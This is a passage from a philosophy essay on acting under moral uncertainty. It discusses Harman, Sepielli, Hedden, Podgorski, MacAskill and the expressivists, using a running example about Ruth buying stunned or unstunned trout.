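To support premise 4, Harman describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its money. Harman thinks Max deserves blame because he cares too little about things that in fact matter. An opponent could say that Max deserves blame only for the careless thinking that led to his belief. Harman replies that this understates his guilt, since he knew that he was killing innocent people. Anne's ignorance, by contrast, excuses her because she doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone. Max's thinking may not even have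 been careless, since ethics is hard and he may have thought about it as much as most people do, listened to his critics and concluded that their morality was for wimps.

One could argue that moral uncertainty still matters if we count only justified moral beliefs. Harman answers that if people can be justified in believing terrible things, perhaps because they trust those who taught them, then Max might be justified in his beliefs and would still deserve blame.

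Sepielli questions premise 2 because "ought" may have several senses, and an act can be right in one of them without being excusable. Harman anticipates a similar objection and replies that an "ought" which considers only a person's moral beliefs is uninteresting. She compares it to what Nora should believe about the age of the earth if we ignore the scientists and consider only Tom, who says it is 6,000 years old. Sepielli agrees that nobody needs to know what Nora should believe on Tom's word alone. But he argues that someone who is unsure of her reasons does need to know what would count as her best try at acting on them, and that she can't work this out without considering how probable the competing moral views are.

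Sepielli would also say that Max's certainty doesn't determine what his best try is, because Max's view, like the father's view about women drivers, has a probability of about zero.

Their disagreement extends to ordinary reasoning. Harman imagines Mary, who trusts a bad method of reasoning and sees that it supports a conclusion. Harman says Mary shouldn't believe the conclusion, because trusting a bad method doesn't make it a good one. Sepielli says believing it is irrational relative to her evidence but rational relative to her view of the method, and that there is no overall verdict. That seems a fair description of Mary, though it won't satisfy anyone who wants to know what she should believe.

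Harman's argument does show that "I acted on my best guess" is not a complete defence. Suppose Ruth thinks carefully, buys the cheaper fish, and is wrong because the trout's pain matters a great deal. Harman could blame her, since Ruth knew how the fish had died. But Ruth can accept this and still need a way to decide which fish to buy on Friday.

### Whether a workable rule exists

Hedden doubts that anyone could state a rule for acting under moral uncertainty:

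1. If moral uncertainty affects what people ought to do, we should expect to find a workable rule that says how.
2. The only serious candidate is to average across moral views.
3. Averaging works only if every view a person takes seriously gives each option a score, and all the scores share a scale.
4. Many reasonable views don't meet these conditions.
5. So moral uncertainty probably doesn't affect what people ought to do.

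He holds the conclusion tentatively, and allows that there might be right answers that no rule captures.

Apart from the problem of finding a shared scale, some moral views cannot be expressed as scores at all. On one such view, it is admirable but optional to give $1,000 to charity. You may give it online, post it so that it arrives later, or keep it. All three options are equally permissible, which suggests that they should have the same score. But if you give, you ought to use the quicker method, so giving online should score higher than posting. No set of scores fits both judgements.

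Averaging the scores that moral theories assign to acts makes it hard to treat giving money away as optional. If giving scores higher than keeping the money, averaging requires a person to give, even if she is certain that giving is optional. If the two score the same, the slightest credence in a mild egoism that favours keeping the money is enough for averaging to require her to keep it.

In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli responds to the worry about scales by arguing that people's doubts often come with a scale. A student who begins to suspect that factory farming is as bad as cruelty to humans concludes that factory farming may be very bad, not that cruelty to humans may be fairly mild. This doesn't solve the problem of optional acts, and Hedden is probably right that no single formula will cover every moral view. But people can make some choices sensibly without one.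 For example, Ruth's compromise between the boiler and the stunning equipment was best across a huge range of scales.

Hedden also doubts that we need a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. If people can discover moral truths by reasoning alone, those truths are always within reach in principle, whereas no amount of thought will tell you whether an unlabelled pill is a painkiller. But the thousandth digit of π can also be found by reasoning alone, and that is little help to someone who has to bet on it before they have time to work it out.

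### A gift from an angel and a gift from a devil

In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski argues that externalists go wrong when a person's beliefs about facts depend on her beliefs about morality. He gives the example of Ulrikke, a wise woman who spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she judges worthiest. If a friend became convinced that relieving poverty was the worthiest cause, he would have more reason to expect to find her at the homeless shelter.

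In Podgorski's main examples, an angel or a devil who knows exactly what is good brings a gift to Heloise, an ethics professor. We can combine the two visits into one choice. Heloise can release the creatures in either the devil's crate (option A) or the angel's box (option B). She is evenly divided between two theories. According to T1, releasing buzzips is good and azzips don't matter. According to T2, releasing azzips is good and buzzips don't matter.

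The devil always packs ten creatures whose release is worthless, and the angel packs one whose release is good. Heloise is therefore certain that T1 is true exactly when the crate holds ten azzips and the box holds a buzzip (state s1). She is also certain that T2 is true exactly when the crate holds ten buzzips and the box holds an azzip (state s2).

| True theory and state | Heloise's credence | A: devil's crate | B: angel's box |
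|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and s1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| T1 and s2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| T2 and s1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| T2 and s2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

An externalist evaluates the options by the true theory and by Heloise's credences about the contents, which are 0.5 for each state. If T1 is true, the expected values are:

Devil's crate: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Angel's box: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

If T2 is true, the figures are the same. So whichever theory is true, under externalism Heloise should open the devil's crate, although she is certain that the angel's box is better.

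The usual averaging rule also goes wrong here if each theory's expected value is calculated from Heloise's overall credences about the contents, because the crate then scores 5 on both theories and so averages 5. Podgorski thinks that people who take moral uncertainty into account can repair their rule fairly easily, for example by having Heloise weight each score by her credence in that combination of theory and state. The crate then scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the box scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. But an externalist can't use this repair, because it relies on Heloise's credences about morality.

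Harman already allows moral beliefs to matter when they are evidence about the facts. If a trusted adviser who shares your sound values says that pressing a button might be gravely wrong, you should suspect that it might kill someone. That exception doesn't help Heloise. Her credences about the contents of the crate are reasonable, and the externalist wrongly ignores how they are connected to her credences about the theories.

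Robinson (2021) argues in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* that externalists can answer even stronger versions of the argument. One answer might be to use the credences Heloise would have about the facts if she knew the true theory. If T1 is true, she should act as if certain of s1 and open the angel's box. But suppose the devil also offers her a bottle that contains lemonade if T1 is true and poison if T2 is true. If T1 is true, this version of externalism permits her to drink it, even though she thinks it is as likely as not to be poison. That is much more reckless than using Carla's syrup, so this answer seems to fail.

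### Uncertainty about the rule itself

Ruth may also be unsure how to handle her moral uncertainty. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 in averaging, under which she should choose the compromise for the village trust, and 0.3 in My Favourite Theory, under which she should buy the boiler. The regress problem is that she seems to need another rule to choose between these two, and she might be unsure about that one too.

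Weatherson reports that externalists think their opponents' principles are either incoherent or unable to do what their opponents want. The regress supports the second charge. If Ruth can't be guided by the moral truth because she is unsure what it is, then she also can't be guided by averaging when she is unsure about that. Some principle has to apply to her whether or not she accepts it, and an externalist will ask why that principle can't be the moral truth.

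Sepielli replies that externalists have the same problem if they want principles people can use. Someone who is certain about morality may still be unsure whether to maximise expected value or be more cautious when she doesn't know the facts. She would need a rule for that uncertainty as well.

He also thinks that a person can become sure what to do without being sure of a rule. Suppose Ruth considers two ways of choosing between averaging and My Favourite Theory. She could follow the rule she thinks is more likely to be right, which is averaging, and choose the compromise. Or she could average across the two rules. If each rule gives the option it recommends 10 points and the other option −10, the compromise scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 and the boiler scores −4. Both methods recommend the compromise, so she doesn't need to decide between them.

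The rules are less likely to agree when a person distinguishes many rules and many options, though Sepielli points out that they might still all exclude some of the same options. He accepts that a person will sometimes have to take a leap of faith.

Philip Trammell has proved a more general result. He assumes that there are finitely many options, that choiceworthiness is measurable at every level of the regress, and that the rules meet other conditions, which are too weak to single out one rule as correct. Then an option's scores converge on a definite value as the person considers ever higher levels.

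For example, suppose an option scores 10 on one moral view and 0 on another, and Ruth has a credence of 0.5 in each. She is also evenly divided between averaging the scores and a cautious rule that gives three-quarters of the weight to the worse one. The option scores 5 under the first rule and 2.5 under the second. If she is equally unsure how to combine those scores, she can apply the same two rules to them, which gives 3.75 and about 3.13. Applying the rules again gives about 3.44 and 3.28. The gap shrinks by three-quarters each time, and both scores approach 3.33.

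The result doesn't help someone who thinks moral views only rank options, because she has no scores to converge. Ruth could also doubt one of Trammell's assumptions, and then she would be relying on a principle she isn't sure of. So the externalist is probably right that some principle must apply to her whatever she thinks of it. But it could be a modest principle about how to act when in doubt, which needn't include the whole truth about what people owe to fish.

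## How firmly to hold a value that cannot be verified

Ruth also has to decide how attached to become to the values she acts on, whatever principle applies when she is in doubt. She has been buying the stunned trout for months, and people who act on a guess for that long can forget that they were guessing.

### Four attitudes to a value

Ruth can believe that preventing a trout's pain is worth £2, which means regarding the claim as true. She can give the claim a credence, which may fall well short of belief. She can also accept it as a basis for action or commit herself to it.

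Acceptance is the least familiar of these attitudes. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose such a policy even though they can't choose what feels true to them. During a trial, for example, a barrister can accept that her client is innocent while privately thinking he did it. Bas van Fraassen drew a similar distinction for science in 1980. He argued that a physicist who accepts a theory of electrons commits herself to working with it, but needs to believe only what it implies about observable things.

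Someone who has committed to a value has bound herself to keep acting on it, even if her opinion changes slightly.

Suppose in January Ruth has a credence of 0.6 in her claim about the trout. She doesn't believe it, just as someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain doesn't believe that it will rain. As the village trust's treasurer, she still accepts it for the annual budget, because the trustees need a settled list of aims. She also promises her niece to buy only stunned trout until Christmas.

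In March she reads a good article arguing the other side, and her credence falls to 0.45. She can't decide to keep it at 0.6, but she can leave the budget alone until the autumn, since reopening it would take three meetings. She also still has to keep her promise, which would have meant little to her niece if it lapsed whenever her credence changed. If the article had convinced her that the claim was true, she might still not have accepted it as treasurer, because the other trustees could have voted to leave fish out of the trust's aims.

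Treating an uncertain claim as true can lead to bad decisions. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.6 that the observer minds the pain, and an observer who minded it would value preventing it at £3. Her estimate of the value of preventing the pain is then 0.6 × £3 = £1.80, so she should not pay £2 to prevent it. But if she took it as a premise that the observer minds, paying would seem to gain her £1. She would do better to accept the £1.80 estimate, because it already includes her doubt.

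### What an estimate requires

If Ruth holds a value as an estimate, she should value something at the average of the observer's possible verdicts, weighted by her credences. If she is 60% confident that the observer would value preventing the pain at £12, and otherwise thinks the observer would value it at nothing, her estimate should be £7.20, although she is certain that the observer would not choose that figure. *Normative uncertainty without theories* (Carr, 2020) defends a decision theory that similarly represents values by a general description of what is valuable, so nobody has to compare rival theories.

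An estimate of this kind also limits what a person can expect of her own future opinions. In Ruth's planned experiment, her credence would rise from 0.6 to about 0.72 if the informed shoppers were more willing to pay, and fall to about 0.43 if they weren't. By her own figures, the chance that they will be more willing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. Her average credence after the experiment is therefore:

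0.58 × 0.72 + 0.42 × 0.43 ≈ 0.60

This is the credence she started with. Her credence is more likely to rise than to fall, but a fall would be larger than a rise, so on average she expects no change. Her valuation is always £12 times her credence, so on average she expects no change in that either. In 1984, van Fraassen defended a related principle about belief, which he called Reflection.

Suppose Ruth notices that she cares more about an animal after reading about it, as happened with hens, lobsters and octopuses. She expects that a month of reading about trout would raise her valuation to £9 on average. She therefore already has evidence for the higher figure and should adopt it now. Otherwise she would be like an investor who expects a share to be worth £9 next month but is willing to sell it today for £7.20. Similarly, a man who says he will probably think eating meat is wrong once he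 has considered it properly should already be more doubtful about eating it.

The rule applies only to changes of mind that count as learning. If Ruth knows that the trout farmer's excellent wine will convince her at dinner tonight that fish feel nothing, that gives her no reason to believe it this afternoon. The wine is easy to classify, but the novel that turns its readers into egoists is harder, because Ruth must decide whether reading it would teach her something or corrupt her before she can apply the rule.

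Ruth's credence also doesn't show how stable her opinion is. MacAskill and colleagues mention a person who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she reads. She is very sure every morning, but her opinion may have changed by the weekend. They also describe someone who starts with a low credence that insects have rights, learns much more, and keeps the same credence, though it would now take more to change her mind. So "how firmly do you hold that?" can be a question about confidence or about stability. Ruth's 0.6 and a fish biologist's 0.6 favour the same purchase on Friday, but Ruth has more reason to expect that a good book would change her credence.

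### What inquiry is worth

Before reading the good book, Ruth can estimate whether it would be worth her time. MacAskill and colleagues borrow a method that decision analysts use to value information about ordinary facts. Suppose an ice-cream seller can reserve a beach stall for $10. He will take in $50 if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks each is equally likely. He gains $15 on average by reserving, so without a forecast he should reserve. A perfect forecast has a 50% chance of saving him the $10, so he should pay up to $5 for it. MacAskill and colleagues propose valuing moral information in the same way, and they define it as anything, such as an argument or an experience, that ought to change a person's confidence in a fundamental moral claim.

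We can apply this to the trust's £20,000. If Ruth learned the observer's verdict first, she would buy the new boiler if trout had no weight and the new stunning equipment if they had some. Whichever hypothesis turned out to be true, her choice would score 10:

0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 10

Without the verdict, her best option is the compromise of repairing the boiler and buying second-hand equipment, which scores 8.4. Knowing the verdict is therefore worth 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 points.

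The omniscient observer's verdict is worth so little here because the compromise is never more than 2 points worse than the best option. If another farm had already bought the second-hand equipment, Ruth's best option would score −2, and the verdict would be worth 12 points.

Ruth can only get fallible opinions, which are worth less. Suppose she can consult judges who are each right 70% of the time about whether the trout's pain matters, and whose mistakes are independent.

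| What Ruth finds out | Worth if the compromise is available | Worth if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The observer's verdict | 1.6 | 12 |
| One judge's opinion | 0 | 3 |
| Three judges' opinions | 0.1 | 5.5 |

Consulting one judge would move Ruth's credence that the pain matters from 60% to either 78% or 39%. She would choose the compromise in either case, so consulting the judge is worth nothing to her while that option is available. She should abandon the compromise only if her credence rose above about 94% or fell below about 3%, and she could read about fish for years without becoming that sure.

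Waiting for an answer can also do more harm than the answer would do good. If the care home's residents would lose 2 points of comfort while Ruth waited, she shouldn't wait even for the observer's verdict. She might want to keep reading out of curiosity or for peace of mind, but those reasons wouldn't justify leaving the residents in the cold.

Moral information can be worth far more than this. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a foundation with $10 million to give either to a malaria charity or to campaigns to free hens from cages. The malaria charity would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. The campaigns would improve the lives of 380 million hens, but the foundation's leader is 99% sure this has no value. She gives 1% credence to the view that improving one hen's life is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million human years,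 so their expected value is 38,000 human years, and she should choose the malaria charity.

If she could find out for certain which view was right, she would have a 1% chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million years. The information is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices. She would change her decision if her credence in the value of the hens' lives rose from 1% to 2.7%, so even fairly weak evidence could be useful to her. Ruth would need overwhelming evidence to change her decision, and would gain very little from it.

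They also describe a student choosing between law, which would let her support her family, and charity work, which would save a hundred lives abroad. She is almost sure that her family matters a hundred times as much as strangers, but has a 5% credence that they matter equally. They calculate that she should be willing to spend about sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics if that would settle the question. They don't recommend this, because she might learn most of what she needs in a few years, and people often do the most good late in their careers. A larger problem is that studying ethics is not guaranteed to settle the question.

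People who expect to learn more have a reason to avoid irreversible choices, because they can't act on what they learn after making one. If the compromise weren't available, Ruth might hire a heater for the winter and decide in the spring, after hearing from one of the judges. By the figures in the table, she should do this if the delay loses less than 3 points. But all winter the farm would go on killing trout without stunning them. And if Ruth never consulted the judge, the delay would have left the residents and the trout worse off for nothing.

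### Being unsure without moral facts

A person who denies that there are moral facts can still be morally uncertain if she isn't sure she is right. An error theorist who is 90% sure of her theory can spread the remaining 10% over moral views as anyone else might. One who is certain of it gives a credence of 0 to the claim that eating trout is wrong, and can be unsure only about what she herself wants or cares about.

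On a response-dependent view, moral uncertainty is uncertainty about how suitable judges would respond, which makes it look rather like empirical uncertainty. If an ideal observer's reaction to the trout is an ordinary psychological fact, then someone who knew every ordinary fact would know whether the pain was bad. The only question left would be which observer to use as the standard, and if nothing settles that question, there is no answer for her to be ignorant of. But Ruth doesn't know every ordinary fact, and she can be as unsure about an imaginary mind's reaction as a realist is about a moral truth.

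Non-cognitivists, many of whom now call themselves expressivists, have more to explain because they think a moral judgement is an attitude such as a desire. Michael Smith (2004), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, turns their trouble with credence into an argument against non-cognitivism. He first published it in 2002, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Moral judgements vary in certitude (how sure the person is), importance (how much she thinks the thing matters) and robustness (how well her confidence survives new information).
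2. If moral judgements are desires, these must be three different features of desires.
3. Desires have only two relevant features, which are their strength and how stable that strength is when new information arrives.
4. So moral judgements aren't desires.

For example, Ruth might be nearly sure that a trout's pain matters slightly, or faintly suspect that it matters enormously. These are different states of mind, but her desire to spare the trout might be equally strong in both. Smith's own theory avoids the problem because he thinks a moral judgement is a belief about what one would want if fully rational. He still held a theory of this general kind in 2024.

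A non-cognitivist could try to represent importance by the strength of Ruth's desire to spare the trout, and certitude by the strength of her desire to have that desire. Smith objects that one could just as well swap the two. MacAskill and colleagues add that certainty has a maximum, whereas desire doesn't seem to. They also imagine a demon who will hurt your family unless you desire to keep all your promises. You would badly want to have that desire, but the threat wouldn't make you any surer that you had a reason to keep them all.

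James Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, gives a better reply. When he wonders whether something is wrong, he is wondering what he would want if he were improved in various ways. His certitude is his confidence that this improved self would want something, and the importance of that thing is how much the improved self would want it. He is sure that his improved self would want him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether it would want him to get married. This is still non-cognitivism, because calling that self "improved" expresses a desire about what sort of person to become. That desire might seem to need the approval of an improved self too, and so on forever. Lenman answers that a well-informed and clever version of himself would probably be content to be that way, so it would approve of the standard that picked it out.

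Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, replies similarly. He holds that a moral judgement combines approval of whatever a certain kind of advisor would recommend with an ordinary belief about what that recommendation would be. People can disagree about which advisor is ideal. He mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect that distrusted reason and knowledge so much that they might have regarded their fully informed selves as something like Satan.

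These replies work for Ruth's doubts about what a particular observer would think of trout. But Ridge acknowledges that it is harder to explain how someone could be unsure which kind of advisor to follow, since on his account her attitudes settle that, not a belief. He thinks this difficulty affects only a few rather philosophical doubts. Ruth's doubt about whether to use Firth's observer or Campbell's is one of them, and the answer may determine whether the trout counts.

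Ridge later tried to measure confidence by how strongly a person's moral judgements motivate her, but gave this up because of objections from Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson. One was that, on this measure, falling in love would make people less sure of all their moral opinions, since those opinions would provide a smaller share of their motivation. In *Normative certitude for expressivists* (2018), Ridge also criticises accounts like Lenman's as too intellectual, because people can be more or less sure of something without any view of their improved selves. He now suggests that expressivists can treat moral confidence as many philosophers treat any other kind, roughly as a willingness to risk things one cares about. This willingness depends on a person's whole outlook, so it needn't be a feature of any single desire.

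That is probably the expressivists' best answer, but it doesn't make Ruth's credence easy to find. She would pay up to £7.20 to spare the trout whether she had a credence of 0.6 that preventing its pain was worth £12 or a credence of 0.9 that it was worth £8. To tell these apart, we would want to see her bet on the moral claim itself, but James Dreier has pointed out that it is unclear what winning would involve. Realists who define confidence by betting have the same problem, so it isn't a special objection to expressivism.

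Expressivists also have to explain why degrees of moral confidence should obey the rules of probability. Julia Staffel treats this as a separate task from finding an attitude that comes in degrees, and she thinks finding one is not especially difficult. If Ruth were 60% sure that buying the cheaper trout was wrong and 60% sure that it wasn't, she would be making a mistake, because the two figures ought to add up to 100%. It is less obvious what mistake she would make by feeling moderately opposed to buying it and moderately unopposed. Expressivists need an argument for obeying the rules if they want to use expected choiceworthiness, and Staffel has examined whether they can adapt the standard ones.

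*Attitudinal Ambivalence* reinterprets moral doubt as ambivalence, which would call for a different response from uncertain belief. This fits some cases well. If Ruth is torn between caring about fish and caring about thrift, she may need to decide between them, and more evidence might not help. But people often agonise over a moral question because they think they could get it wrong. People don't agonise that way over whether to call a man with thinning hair bald, even though they may feel pulled both ways.

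### Waiting for a hypothetical self

If some moral questions have no answer until a person decides, it would be a mistake to keep trying to estimate one. Carlsmith makes a similar criticism of people who look for their values in what an idealised version of themselves would want, just as realists look for theirs in the facts. He calls this attitude passive, drawing on a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

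He illustrates the danger with a simple theory on which people should do whatever they would do with full information. Suppose a man who accepts this theory acquires full information and asks himself what he should do. Under the theory, he should do whatever he would do with full information. He now has full information, so he tries to work out what he would do, and finds that he would do whatever he should. He can escape this circle by choosing, but he has spent so long trying to conform to a standard that he may not know how.

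Carlsmith grants that this circle doesn't affect theories based on reactions that simply arise in a person, such as desires. It therefore doesn't affect Firth's theory, in which the observer feels disapproval without first asking what an observer would feel. Ruth doesn't wait for her observer either, since she buys a fish every Friday.

Carlsmith's broader complaint is that people have to create some of their values. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, because what he would value under certain conditions is only another fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but isn't much cleverer than he is. If this ghost told him not to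 do something, he would be inclined to listen. But if it made copies of itself, altered their minds and built a civilisation he couldn't understand, he would trust it less and less. Eventually, deciding whether to follow it would be more like creating his values than discovering them.

How far this applies to Ruth depends on what her observer does. If the observer reveals values that exist anyway, she can't make the trout's pain unimportant by choosing to. If an ideal advisor creates her values, and several versions of her would make equally good advisors, Carlsmith seems right that she must choose among them. If she refused, she would still be living by whatever values she happened to have, so she wouldn't be neutral.

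People who choose early often choose badly. If John Newton had decided as a young captain that loyalty to his fellow slave traders was part of who he was, and had refused to reconsider, he would have been creating his own values in the way Carlsmith describes. He would also have missed the reasons that later made him an abolitionist. People usually can't tell whether they have reached a question that only they can settle or have just grown tired of thinking about it.

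Further reflection can be risky for someone who already cares about something. If different ways of reflecting would lead Ruth to the same values, she loses by trusting her present convictions too soon. But if they would lead to different values, with nothing to choose between them, she can lose what she already cares about by following one of them wherever it goes. A man devoted to his brother would give up a great deal if an arbitrary course of reflection left him no longer caring about his brother. So the argument for waiting is strongest for people whose values are still vague and weakest for those with firm convictions, including some who, like the young Newton, are badly mistaken.

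It helps to ask what a commitment is for and how hard it would be to undo. A couple who adopt a child shouldn't tell her that their devotion is an estimate that they may revise as evidence comes in. She needs to rely on them, and they can still change their minds about almost everything else, including what is good for her. Ruth has no similar need to make a lifelong commitment about trout. She could resolve to buy the stunned fish and reconsider every January, which would save her from reopening the question on every visit to the fishmonger. Amending the trust's deed so that no future treasurer could ever spend money on fish would be much riskier, because her successors may know more about trout and have better ideas about what trout are owed.
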